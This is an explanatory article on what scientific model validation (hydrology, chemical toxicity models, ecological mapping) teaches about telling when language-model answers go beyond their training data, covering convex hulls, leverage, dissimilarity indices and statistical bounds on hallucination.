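# Lessons from scientific model validation for judging when AI answers are extrapolations

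## What extrapolation and model validation mean

Extrapolation means giving an output for conditions that a model's data do not cover. Model validation means finding out how far a model's outputs can be trusted, and for what use. Hydrologists, ecologists and climate scientists have had to think hard about both, because people tend to want predictions for conditions that no one has measured, such as a flood bigger than any on record or a future climate. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar problem. They will answer nearly any question in good prose, and the prose looks much the same whether thousands of documents support the answer or none do.

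### Fitting and testing a model of a river

A rainfall-runoff model uses weather data, mostly rain and temperature, to calculate a river's flow at a gauge, a station that measures how much water passes. Its equations for soil, plants and groundwater contain parameters, numbers that nobody can measure directly for a whole valley. One parameter might be how much rain the soil takes up before the rest runs off. If it is 40 millimetres, a storm of 60 millimetres leaves 20 to run off, and a storm of 90 millimetres leaves 50. The second storm brings 1.5 times the rain but produces 2.5 times the runoff. Real models have many more parts, but this example shows why scaling a river's flow in proportion to rainfall doesn't work.

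The modeller does not know the 40 beforehand. To find it, he or she takes years with records of both rain and flow and adjusts the parameters until the computed flow matches the measured one. Hydrologists call this calibration. (For language models the same word means something else, the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right.)

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes a common test in which the modeller divides the record in two, fits the model on one part, runs it on the other and compares the results with the data. This is a withheld-data test, since the second part should play no role in the fitting. But Oreskes and her colleagues point out that the first comparison usually disappoints, so the modeller tunes the parameters again and the supposed test becomes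 more fitting. Even a pass without retuning is evidence mainly about years like those in the record, which is why the hydrologist Vít Klemeš proposed harder ways to split it.

### Four ways to lie outside the data

Whether data "cover" a case depends on the definition of "cover". We can picture each day in the river's record as a point in a space whose axes are the model's inputs, such as that day's rain and the wetness of the soil. Modellers call this the predictor space.

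A new day can lie beyond the range of a single variable. If the heaviest storm on record brought 60 millimetres of rain, a storm of 90 is outside the range. If no recorded storm had exceeded 40, the record would not show what happens once the soil is full, and a model could pass every test on it but fail at the first real flood. Guidance from the OECD (2007) on models of chemical toxicity gives a simpler example. A straight line relates the narcotic effect of alcohols to their molecular weight, based on data for ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. The line applies to pentanol, which sits between butanol and hexanol, but methanol and octanol fall outside its range because one is lighter than all five and the other is heavier. Caution is warranted outside the range because in another family of chemicals, the aldehydes, molecules with more than ten carbon atoms act by a different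 mechanism, and the relationship found for the shorter ones breaks down.

Sometimes a new case combines familiar values in a way that doesn't appear in the data. For example, a record might contain heavy summer storms on dry soil and light winter rain on wet soil. A day of heavy rain on wet soil would be within the recorded ranges for both rainfall and soil moisture, but it would resemble no day in the record and would be the most likely to flood. Checking each variable's range separately would accept that day. The OECD guidance lists this as a weakness of the method, because it ignores how the variables go together.

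The box can also contain regions with little or no data. The guidance warns that no one has shown that the relationship holds in the empty spaces inside the ranges, and that drawing a tighter outline around the data does not fully solve this. Coverage here depends on how dense the data are, so it is a matter of degree. If only two of the forty years in a model's data were very wet, the model has some basis for predicting the next wet year, but not much.

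In the last case, unlike the others, the relationship between the inputs and the flow has changed. If a town paves over half the valley, the same 60 millimetres of rain on the same wet soil will send more water past the gauge than before. The model will be wrong even though the new inputs closely resemble many of the old ones. Hydrologists call this non-stationarity. Checking the inputs can't reveal it unless paving is one of them. Otherwise, detecting it requires new measurements of the flow or knowledge of what happened in the valley.

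In practice these causes mix. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared earlier models' forecasts with what happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. Some rested on a mistaken picture of the system, and some faced changes the modellers had not foreseen, such as a shift in climate. In several cases the record used for fitting was too short to show the range of natural conditions. Five studies is a small sample, but the models had matched their past data well.

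### The applicability domain

The chemical examples come from a practical dispute. Toxicity models estimate from a molecule's structure what a laboratory test would find, and regulators had to decide when to accept the estimate in place of the test. An industry workshop at Setubal in Portugal proposed a set of principles in 2002. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, agreed on a revised version. Under the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), a model should come with five things:

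1. a defined endpoint, meaning the effect that it predicts
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability
4. appropriate measures of fit, robustness and predictive power
5. an explanation in terms of mechanism, if possible

According to its notes, the third principle is there because such models simplify, so they inevitably cannot give reliable predictions for some kinds of chemicals.

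An applicability domain is the set of inputs for which one can expect a model's tested accuracy to hold. It has no single correct border. According to the OECD guidance, a wider domain covers more chemicals but with lower reliability, so the user has to choose between the two. Environmental scientists later applied the term to maps. Their best-known version is Meyer and Pebesma's area of applicability, which is based on distances to the training data. Mahoney (2023) provides software for it in *waywiser*.

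A model's prediction can be wrong even for a chemical inside its domain. The chemical can have a familiar structure and familiar properties but act by a mechanism that the model does not capture, or the body may convert it into something else. Such cases led to the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), which adds a separate check for each prediction because even a valid model can produce an unacceptable one. The framework also contains a warning that applies fairly well to language models. Some toxicity models look for known harmful fragments in a molecule, and they may predict no effect simply because their training never included the fragment in question.

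Another article from the field, *Applicability domain*, divides the idea into confidence in the model, in a single prediction, and in a decision based on that prediction. People often don't distinguish between these when they discuss whether a chatbot "is reliable".

### Can anyone prove a model right?

Oreskes and colleagues objected to the words "verified" and "validated", which agencies were then applying to models of, among other things, the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They start from the logical point that one can prove a statement true only in a closed system, where nothing outside the statement can interfere. In their example, a person says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the person is out because of a death in the family, a possibility the statement left out even though it was made honestly.

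Models of nature always leave something out. Their inputs are incomplete, since no one can sample every metre of an aquifer. Small-scale measurements have to represent blocks of ground that may be kilometres wide, and the measurements themselves rest on assumptions about instruments and conditions.

A model can match observations and still be wrong, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel. Concluding from the match that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It is like knowing that someone stays home when it rains, finding them at home, and deducing that it must be raining. Agreement with observations therefore confirms a model only by degrees, and more strongly when the observations are many and varied. The paper that makes this argument adds in passing that the same no doubt holds for many artificial intelligence models.

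The logic is hard to fault, but it applies to every scientific hypothesis, as the authors accept. Knowing that neither of two flood models can be proven does little to help an engineer choose between them.

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that evidence can support or undermine the claim that a model is adequate for a purpose. It makes little sense to ask whether evidence confirms the model itself, because modellers usually simplify deliberately and know from the start that parts of their model are false. Parker defines a model as adequate if, in a given type of use, the purpose is very likely to be achieved. The type of use includes who uses the model, by what method and in what circumstances. For example, a storm-surge model might be adequate for telling trained forecasters whether the sea will pass a danger level within 48 hours, in a climate like today's.

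On this view, a good record at one task may be weak evidence of how well a model will do at another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes climate scientists who gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

Modellers can sometimes test a model's adequacy directly, for example by comparing a sample of forecasts of a wind farm's output with what the farm produced. Often a direct test isn't practical. A model of drifting fallout has to be tested before a reactor breach happens, so modellers try it on other materials in other places, and then have to judge how similar those cases are to a breach. If the model works over flat ground, for instance, that is weak evidence that it would work for a reactor among hills.

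Parker's longest example is a model for ranking water policies in the Rhine delta up to the end of this century. The evaluators could not test it directly, so they checked whether it placed historical lake levels on the correct side of damage thresholds, and whether experts found its response to altered dikes plausible. They then declared the model adequate without explaining why those checks were enough. This is a general problem, and Parker says more work is needed on how to combine such evidence.

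Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses the case of microbiome data to argue that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good standard when the people who generate data are not the people who use them. The gap between a language model's developer and its millions of users is surely wider, because the developer cannot list their purposes in advance.

### How a language model comes to give an answer

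A language model also has parameters and a body of data, the training corpus. Before training begins, developers clean and filter an immense number of examples from across the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The next stage, pretraining, often uses the most computation and data, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The model usually receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole corpus. This resembles fitting the river model to its record, except that a language model has billions of parameters and no single one has a plain meaning like "water the soil can hold".

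The resulting model imitates the distribution of text in the corpus. How well it does this depends on whether there is a pattern to learn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) contrast spelling, which follows regularities, with birthdays, which do not. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

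Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly with human ratings of its answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work finding that this made models more truthful on several tests, but also work suggesting that it can favour answers that merely sound plausible. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on how tests are graded. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing scores higher than abstaining.

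In web retrieval, a search tool finds pages when the user asks a question, and the program gives their text to the model along with the question. This can supply facts that are rare in the corpus or newer than the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the corpus holds little or nothing. Answers still need checking, as Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluLens*. The page may be wrong or about something else, and the model's answer may depart from it.

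A language model writes well-documented and invented statements by the same procedure, one probable word after another, and this procedure doesn't link a sentence to a source. A hydrologist can compare a new storm with past ones and see how much it differs. For a language model, the relevant evidence could be anywhere in the training data, as Bang and colleagues observe, and outsiders can seldom search those data. Even for several popular question sets, it is generally not established that the training data contain the answers, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026).

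### Outside the data, unsupported and wrong

"Outside the data", "unsupported" and "wrong" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A question is outside the data when the corpus does not cover it, in one of the senses above. An answer is unsupported when neither the corpus nor the retrieved text contains enough evidence for it, directly or through valid inference. An answer is wrong when it does not match the world.

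An answer can appear in the training data, be supported, or be correct without being all three. The sum of two long numbers may appear nowhere in the corpus, yet arithmetic supports the right answer. A guessed birthday is unsupported but will still be right about once in 365 tries. Bang and colleagues give the opposite case, a model with a September 2023 cutoff that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. Its training data support that answer, but it has been wrong since the 2024 Paris games. They also describe a model that discusses a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop as if it were real, an answer that is absent from the training data, unsupported and wrong.

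Whether an answer is supported also depends on which text it is checked against. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied page gives 2001 as the year Google was founded. The model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the page.

Researchers disagree about which of these faults to call hallucination. Bang and colleagues use the word only for conflict with the training data or the supplied text, while Kalai and colleagues mainly use it for plausible falsehoods. In the broad sense, which covers both, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact.

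Three questions about rivers show what the distinctions do in practice.

- Where does the Rhine rise? In the Swiss Alps, as countless documents state. This is a common fact.
- What was the highest flow in the last decade at one particular small gauge? This is a rare fact. The number may exist in a single table on a single agency's website, possibly newer than the cutoff, and there is no pattern from which to work it out. A model can still produce a figure of a believable size, because the corpus is full of small rivers. Retrieval solves the problem if it finds the right table and the right gauge.
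- How much higher would that peak have been with 50% more rain? The answer has to be derived, and probably no document contains it.

A sound inference from the soil, the storm and the shape of the valley could justify an answer to that last question, even if no text covers it. The recorded peak is only a starting point. In the valley whose soil takes up 40 millimetres, raising a 60-millimetre storm by half multiplies the runoff by two and a half, but the wrong answer, "about 50% higher", would read just as smoothly as the right one. A rainfall-runoff model might also do poorly here if its record included no storm that large.

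## What the mathematics says about answers outside the data

Two standard statistical calculations, the convex hull and leverage, can detect new combinations of familiar values, such as heavy rain on wet soil. Both use only the inputs, so a modeller can run them before anyone has measured the flow.

### Two tests on a small regression

Suppose the record holds six days, and heavy rain always fell on fairly dry soil. The modeller fits the equation flow = a + b × rain + c × wetness to those days, then uses it to predict the flow on two new days, A and B.

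| Day | Rain (mm) | Soil wetness (%) | Inside the hull? | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 10 | 70 | yes | 0.40 |
| Recorded | 10 | 60 | yes | 0.55 |
| Recorded | 20 | 70 | yes | 0.55 |
| Recorded | 40 | 30 | yes | 0.55 |
| Recorded | 50 | 40 | yes | 0.55 |
| Recorded | 50 | 30 | yes | 0.40 |
| New day A | 50 | 70 | no | 4.17 |
| New day B | 30 | 50 | yes | 0.17 |

The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data points. With two variables, it is like a rubber band stretched around pins. A new day lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of recorded days, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. Day A is within the recorded range of both rain and wetness, but it can't be such an average. Rain plus wetness is between 70 and 90 for every recorded day, and therefore for every weighted average of those days, but it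 is 120 for day A. With many variables, a computer has to search for the weights. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, set up this search as a linear programme, which runs quickly even when computing the hull itself would be impractical.

Leverage, or the hat value, is h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x. Here X is the table of recorded inputs, with one row per day and a 1 at the start of each row for the constant a, and x holds the same entries for the new day. The term (X′X)⁻¹ is large in directions where the recorded inputs have little spread. If the equation has the right form, the variance of the fitted flow is h times the variance of the measurement scatter. The standard error for day A is therefore √4.17, or about 2.0, times the standard deviation of the scatter, compared with at most 0.74 times on the recorded days. A common rule flags a case when its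 leverage exceeds three times the average for the recorded days. That average equals the number of coefficients divided by the number of recorded days, here 3/6, so the threshold is 1.5.

Day B passes both tests with the best scores in the table, yet no recorded day is near it. The six recorded days form two clusters, and day B is in the gap between them. If the soil fills up somewhere in that gap, the fitted equation could be badly wrong there, and leverage would not reveal this because its calculation assumes the equation's form is correct. Barbiero and his co-authors similarly accept that a model may do better just outside the hull, close to known cases, than in a sparse region inside it.

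They also compared accuracy inside and outside the hull for three common classification methods on 109 public data sets. They used the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Logistic regression scored 0.82 inside the hull and 0.78 outside, a support vector machine 0.85 and 0.76, and a random forest 0.88 and 0.82. All three methods did worse outside the hull, but rejecting every case there would throw away a lot of good predictions.

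The hull is perhaps more useful when a program searches for the best design, for example the strongest concrete mix according to a fitted model. The search can settle on a mix far from any tested mix, where the model's estimate is wrong. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) describes ways to confine the search to the box of recorded ranges, the hull, or the hull plus a margin, which is added because the plain hull may be too strict when there are many variables.

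### With many variables, nearly everything is outside

If a new case comes from the same source as 100 training cases, it is equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks on any single variable. It falls outside the observed range only if it ranks lowest or highest, so its chance of being inside is 99/101, or about 98%. For 20 independent variables, the chance of being inside on all of them is (99/101)²⁰, or about 67%. For 200 it is about 2%, so the new case will almost always be outside the range on at least one variable, even though it comes from the same source as the training cases.

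Correlation between variables raises the chance that a new case falls inside the box, and so does more data. If all 200 variables moved together, the chance would still be 98%. If they were independent, about 580 cases would bring it back up to one half. The box is a more lenient test than the hull, which lies inside the box and excludes its corners. Keeping new cases inside the hull takes far more data.

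*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem that Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved in 1988. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, when d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the data unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d data points. At d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. This number is only a guide because the theorem concerns the limit of large d, but the threshold grows exponentially with d.

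Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and his colleagues measured what share of test images lay inside the hull of the training images in three standard collections (the handwritten digits of MNIST, the small pictures of CIFAR and the photographs of ImageNet). They did this for small central patches and for blurred, shrunken versions of whole images. In both cases the share fell exponentially as they kept more pixels, and was close to zero well before they reached the full image.

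Even after a trained network rearranges the images, most new ones fall outside the hull of the old ones when the comparison uses 30 of the numbers the network calculates for each picture. The researchers tested this with a network trained on ImageNet, which calculates 512 numbers per picture. With 10 of those numbers, picked at random, 90% of ImageNet's test photographs lay inside the hull of a million training photographs. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. For CIFAR the shares were 92%, 21% and 0%, and for the digits 95%, 52% and 14%.

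Networks classify images like these very well. If 99% of test cases lie outside the hull and the network gets most of them right, being outside the hull can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Leverage has a related problem, since (X′X)⁻¹ doesn't exist when the equation has more coefficients than there are cases. Barbiero and his co-authors likewise call the hull useless when variables outnumber cases.

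### Do fewer effective dimensions rescue the hull?

One objection is that real data don't fill all those dimensions. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but lighting, angle and a few other factors may account for most of the variation. Perhaps the effective dimension is low enough for the convex hull to separate interpolation from extrapolation.

Balestriero and colleagues tested this on artificial data. In one experiment, the points lay on a bent line, so a single number fixed each point's position. The amount of data needed still grew exponentially as the researchers placed the line in spaces of more and more dimensions. In another experiment, the points lay in a flat four-dimensional slice of the larger space, and adding dimensions to that space did not increase the amount of data needed. That amount therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds all the data.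 If the data curve through many dimensions, having few underlying causes doesn't reduce it.

A date can lie outside the convex hull of the recorded data even when predicting for it should be easy. Modellers often encode the day of the year as a point on a circle, so that 31 December sits next to 1 January. If the record covers 100 evenly spaced dates, the hull is a polygon with its corners on the circle. All the remaining dates fall on the arcs just outside its sides, but none is more than about two days from a recorded date.

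The hull test can also fail when data are only nearly flat, because a new case may fall just outside a thin hull. In the 109 data sets, Barbiero and colleagues found that fewer test cases fell inside the hull when the effective dimension was low relative to the number of variables (the correlation was 0.81). The reply is probably right about why models succeed on high-dimensional data, but that is a reason to measure how far a new case is from the nearest data rather than rely on the hull.

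### A question has no agreed coordinates

All of this assumes that we know what the axes are. A hydrologist chooses rain, temperature and soil wetness, but there is no such list for questions to a language model. The model converts each piece of a word into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so even a short question becomes a point with many thousands of coordinates. By the argument above, practically every new question would lie outside the hull of the old ones.

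Several groups have turned whole questions into single embeddings and measured the distances between them, but those distances depend on which program produces the embeddings. Questions that are close together can also need different facts. "What was the highest flow in 1994?" and the same question about 1995 differ by only one digit, but they need different facts. It also isn't clear what an average of two sentences would mean. A 30-millimetre day is halfway between a 10-millimetre day and a 50-millimetre day, but no sentence is halfway between "The Rhine rises in the Swiss Alps" and "The Thames rises in Gloucestershire".

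A more basic difficulty is that valid inference can produce statements that aren't in the corpus. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, from systematic ones, such as 572 < 120523. The inequality needn't appear in the corpus, because it follows from a rule. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get such facts wrong. AI systems have also proved theorems whose proofs no document contained. So a statement's absence from the corpus is weak evidence against it if it follows from a rule, and much stronger evidence if it doesn't.

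Coverage doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered "1". The researchers assume that the two models had similar training data, and conclude that the error came from how V3 worked rather than from gaps in its training data.

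*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives another example, in which someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The same researchers wrote 2,925 questions, each with a short biography that fitted two scientists and one fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight model set-ups, and many errors remained even where the model gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately.

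### A literal use of the hull, on one circuit

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) nevertheless apply the convex hull directly to language models in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They say a task is beyond a model's "novelty horizon" if it requires an output outside the hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations don't contain, or information from after its training. They conclude that better prompts or larger models cannot overcome this limit.

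Kimuya and his co-authors take their evidence from one electrical circuit. An earlier experiment had measured the voltage and current in a short-circuited low-voltage circuit with three diodes that limited the voltage. They asked a GPT-5.2 model to write programs that would generate such data, once from the nominal voltages and currents alone and once from the full experimental procedure. With a 2.5-volt supply, the real circuit settled at about 0.91 volts and 8.5 amperes. Without the procedure, the model's program produced 2.5 volts and 50 amperes, about sixteen times the real power. With the procedure, it produced 0.05 volts and 4.9 amperes. Asking the model for the numbers directly, without a program, also gave bad data.

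Those large errors are a warning against using invented measurements, but we can't learn much about hulls from them. Kimuya and his co-authors define the hull "in an appropriate vector space", but for the circuit they neither choose a space nor compute a hull. They argue that the combination of diodes, metal resistance and sensor noise is too unusual to be a mixture of textbook examples. They may be right, but that is a judgement about novelty, not a calculation. In any space with hundreds of dimensions, a calculation would very likely show that the textbook exercises on Ohm's law, which they place safely inside the hull, are outside it as well.

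The results also fit the theory poorly. The theory predicts reasonable data below 0.3 volts, where the circuit should act as a plain resistor and the task is supposedly inside the hull. Above 0.3 volts, it predicts collapse. All of the data from the guided program were below 0.3 volts, but they were still wrong because voltage decreased as current increased, which doesn't happen in a plain resistor. The real measurements were all above 0.3 volts, so there were none to compare with the program's data in the lower range.

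Kimuya and colleagues also rely heavily on the finding that resistance in the generated data equals voltage divided by current almost to the last digit. They take this as proof that the model did not treat voltage and current as separate noisy measurements. But they had asked for a computed resistance, and dividing one column by the other gives that agreement however noisy the columns are. Their reference law, when fitted to the real measurements, also has a slightly negative R², which means it predicts voltage a little worse than always using the average would. They attribute this to fitting a nonlinear law to noisy, mostly linear data. The typical error is small, under 4%, but the negative R² still makes the law a weak standard for judging other data.

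One circuit and one model are enough to show that a failure occurs, but not where a boundary lies or that no future model will cross it. The prompt without the procedure didn't mention the diodes, so an electrical engineer given it would have missed them too.

### Counting the facts seen only once

Another result, which needs no axes, came from Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on the population frequencies of species. Suppose a naturalist nets 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them belong to species that were caught only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 50/1,000, or 5%. This is because a butterfly picked at random from the 1,000 has a 5% chance of being one of those 50, the only ones whose species are missing from the other 999.

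Kalai and Vempala put facts in place of species. The argument has four steps:

1. The share of training examples whose fact appears only once estimates how much of future text will state facts that the corpus lacks.
2. A well-calibrated model, in the sense that its probabilities match real frequencies, must give about that much probability to statements it has not seen.
3. If the facts are arbitrary, nothing in the corpus separates the true unseen statements from the false ones.
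4. False ones are far more numerous (364 wrong birthdays for each right one), so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

The hallucination rate is therefore at least about the share of facts seen once, minus the miscalibration and small corrections. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result to say that the hallucination rate roughly equals the share of facts that are unseen, and adds other lower bounds.

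Kalai and Vempala's version has the model produce text without any question. Kalai and colleagues later extended it to questions and to the answer "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, their bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples that state a fact appearing only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ is the miscalibration.

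Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday. Of these, 20 million concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, and the other 80 million concern 5 million better-known people. Then s is 20%. The corrections subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a model with δ = 0 gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep the rate down to about 20%, so the 18% minimum can't be raised much. A smaller corpus weakens the bound. With one million statements and the same s, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%, and with ten thousand there is no guaranteed minimum.

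The 20% is the share of statements that are about people who appear only once in the corpus. There are 20 million such people, or 80% of the 25 million people in it. The model could memorise all of them, but their share of the statements estimates what share of questions will be about people missing from the corpus entirely. This estimate assumes that users ask about people as often as the corpus mentions them, so someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect a higher rate.

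The other assumptions are also strong: the corpus contains no errors, each fact has a single wording, and the examples are independent draws from a world that doesn't change. The count can't cover events after the knowledge cutoff, just as the naturalist's 5% doesn't apply to another island. Developers also remove duplicates from their corpora, which changes how many facts appear once. The facts must also have no pattern. Kalai and Vempala point out that if many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and make fewer mistakes about lunches.

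A low share of once-seen facts doesn't guarantee accuracy. Most publication titles appear many times, on CVs, in indexes and in other papers, so that share gives little reason to expect models to invent them. Yet when Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong one. There must be another cause, perhaps that the model has too little room to store every title. Even where the bound applies, it gives an error rate for a whole class of questions and doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

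A model can avoid errors by abstaining. For example, one that has memorised all 25 million birthdays and answers "I don't know" about everyone else makes no errors. The bound still holds because this model is badly calibrated. The missing people have birthdays in real text, but the model never produces them. Here δ is about 20 percentage points, which cancels the 20% from the count. Pretraining pushes models away from this solution because, when δ is large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would predict the corpus better. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining.

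Post-training can teach a model to abstain, if the scoring makes it worthwhile. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and scoring a right answer 1 point, a wrong answer −9 and "I don't know" 0. At exactly 90% confidence, answering and abstaining then have the same expected score. A blind guess at a birthday, which can only gain points under ordinary marking, would lose almost 9 on average.

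## Measuring distance from the data in environmental models

Environmental scientists often map something they have measured at only a few hundred sites, such as soil carbon or the number of plant species. They fit a model that relates the measurements to climate and terrain, which are already mapped, and then use it to predict a value for every square of the new map, even where no measured site is similar. With many variables, nearly every square would fail the convex hull test, so a common alternative is to measure how far each square is from the most similar site. This distance is in predictor space, so two deserts on different continents can be close together.

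*Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) describes a world map of soil nematodes, a group of tiny worms, that includes predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although there were no training data from either. Mapmakers often leave out Antarctica because it is obviously too different from the training data, but an unusual combination of climate and terrain is much harder to spot. Meyer and Pebesma proposed calculating a dissimilarity index for each square of the map and setting a cut-off. The squares below the cut-off form the area of applicability, where the model's error should, on average, match its error in cross-validation. In cross-validation, the modeller divides the data into parts called folds and tests the model on each fold after fitting it on the others.

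### Calculating the dissimilarity index

The calculation has four steps:

1. Scale each input by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation there. This puts millimetres of rain and percentages of wetness on a common scale.
2. Multiply each scaled input by its importance to the model. For a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, a usual measure of importance is how much the error grows when one shuffles that input's values among the cases.
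3. Calculate the straight-line distance from the new case to every training case, and keep the smallest.
4. Divide it by the average distance between all pairs of training cases.

Suppose a river model has two inputs, and rain is twice as important as soil wetness. The table compares a new day with the most similar day in the record.

| | Rain | Soil wetness |
|---|---|---|
| New day | 82 mm | 64% |
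| Nearest recorded day | 50 mm | 40% |
| Difference | 32 mm | 24 points |
| Standard deviation in the record | 20 mm | 10 points |
| Scaled difference | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Importance | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Weighted difference | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The distance is √(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3.0. If recorded days are on average 2.0 apart, the dissimilarity index is 3.0/2.0 = 1.5. An index of 0 means the new day has exactly the same inputs as a recorded day. An index above 1 means the new day is further from the nearest recorded day than recorded days are, on average, from each other.

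The weights keep a case from looking strange just because it has an unusual value for an input that hardly affects the model. In one of Meyer and Pebesma's simulations, the correlation between the index and the true error was 0.71 with weights and 0.62 without them.

### Setting the cut-off

To set the cut-off, the modeller also calculates an index for each training case that measures its distance to the nearest training case in a different fold. These values show how far from its data the model predicted during cross-validation. If a new case is no further from the training data than that, the cross-validation error should be a fair guide to the model's error on that case.

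Meyer and Pebesma first set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of these values. Their software, CAST, now uses the largest value that remains after removing outliers, according to its manual, *'caret' Applications for Spatial-Temporal Models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues). An outlier is any value above the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. If the upper quartile is 0.6 and the interquartile range is 0.3, the cut-off can be at most 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 1.05, so the new day, with an index of 1.5, is outside the area of applicability.

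### Older checks in ecology

Ecologists who predict where a species could live in a new region or climate already had other checks, including the multivariate environmental similarity surface, which Jane Elith, Michael Kearney and Steven Phillips introduced in 2010. It scores each variable at a place separately, from 100 near the middle of the recorded values down to 0 at the edge of their range. Values outside that range score below 0. The place's overall score is the lowest of these, so a negative score means that at least one variable is out of range.

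Mohsen Mesgaran, Roger Cousens and Bruce Webber published ExDet, short for "extrapolation detection", in 2014. It first checks whether each variable is within its range in the training data. It then looks for new combinations of variables using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from the centre of the data, allowing for correlation between the variables. A case within every range still counts as new if it is further from the centre than any training case.

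The six-day record from the regression example shows how the three methods differ. Day A combined heavy rain with wet soil, which never occurred together in the record. Day B fell in the gap between the record's two clusters. The dissimilarity index below gives rain and wetness equal weight and treats each recorded day as its own fold.

| Check | When it flags a case | Day A | Day B |
|---|---|---|---|
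| Similarity surface | below 0 | 67 | 100 |
| ExDet (distance from the centre, as a multiple of the furthest recorded day's) | above 1 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Dissimilarity index | above 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The similarity surface flags neither day. ExDet flags day A but rates day B as perfectly typical, because day B is exactly at the centre of the data, even though there are no data points there. The dissimilarity index flags both days.

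But that result depends on the folds. If each cluster is a fold, every recorded day's nearest neighbour has to come from the other cluster, so the cut-off rises to about 1.5 and both new days are inside the area of applicability. The cross-validation error now comes from the much harder task of predicting one cluster from the other, so the expected accuracy within this larger area is lower.

Meyer and Pebesma found the same trade-off in a simulation with 500 training points in 50 clusters. With random folds, the cross-validation error was 0.021, close to the true error of 0.024 inside the area. Leaving out whole clusters made the area considerably larger, and the cross-validation error of 0.039 was again close to the true error inside it, 0.043.

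### Testing the index on an invented Europe

Testing whether a high index goes with large errors requires true values in places unlike any of the training sites, where usually nobody has measured anything. Meyer and Pebesma therefore created an artificial response to map. They took real maps of 19 climate variables for Europe and used a formula to combine six of them into something like how well each place would suit an imaginary species. Then they fitted random forests to the response at only 25 to 100 randomly chosen points. Because the formula gives the correct response for every square, they could calculate the model's error everywhere.

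They did this 972 times, using 81 versions of the response, four sample sizes and three random draws of each. They measured error as root-mean-square error (RMSE), a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses. With the cut-off at the 95th percentile, the true error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. In one example with 50 points and a response between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside.

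The close average match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meyer and Pebesma tried six cut-offs on these simulations and chose the 95th percentile for giving the best match. They recommend it with reservations, since all the simulations had a similar design. The difference between inside and outside is more convincing, because choosing the cut-off this way did not guarantee that it would be so large.

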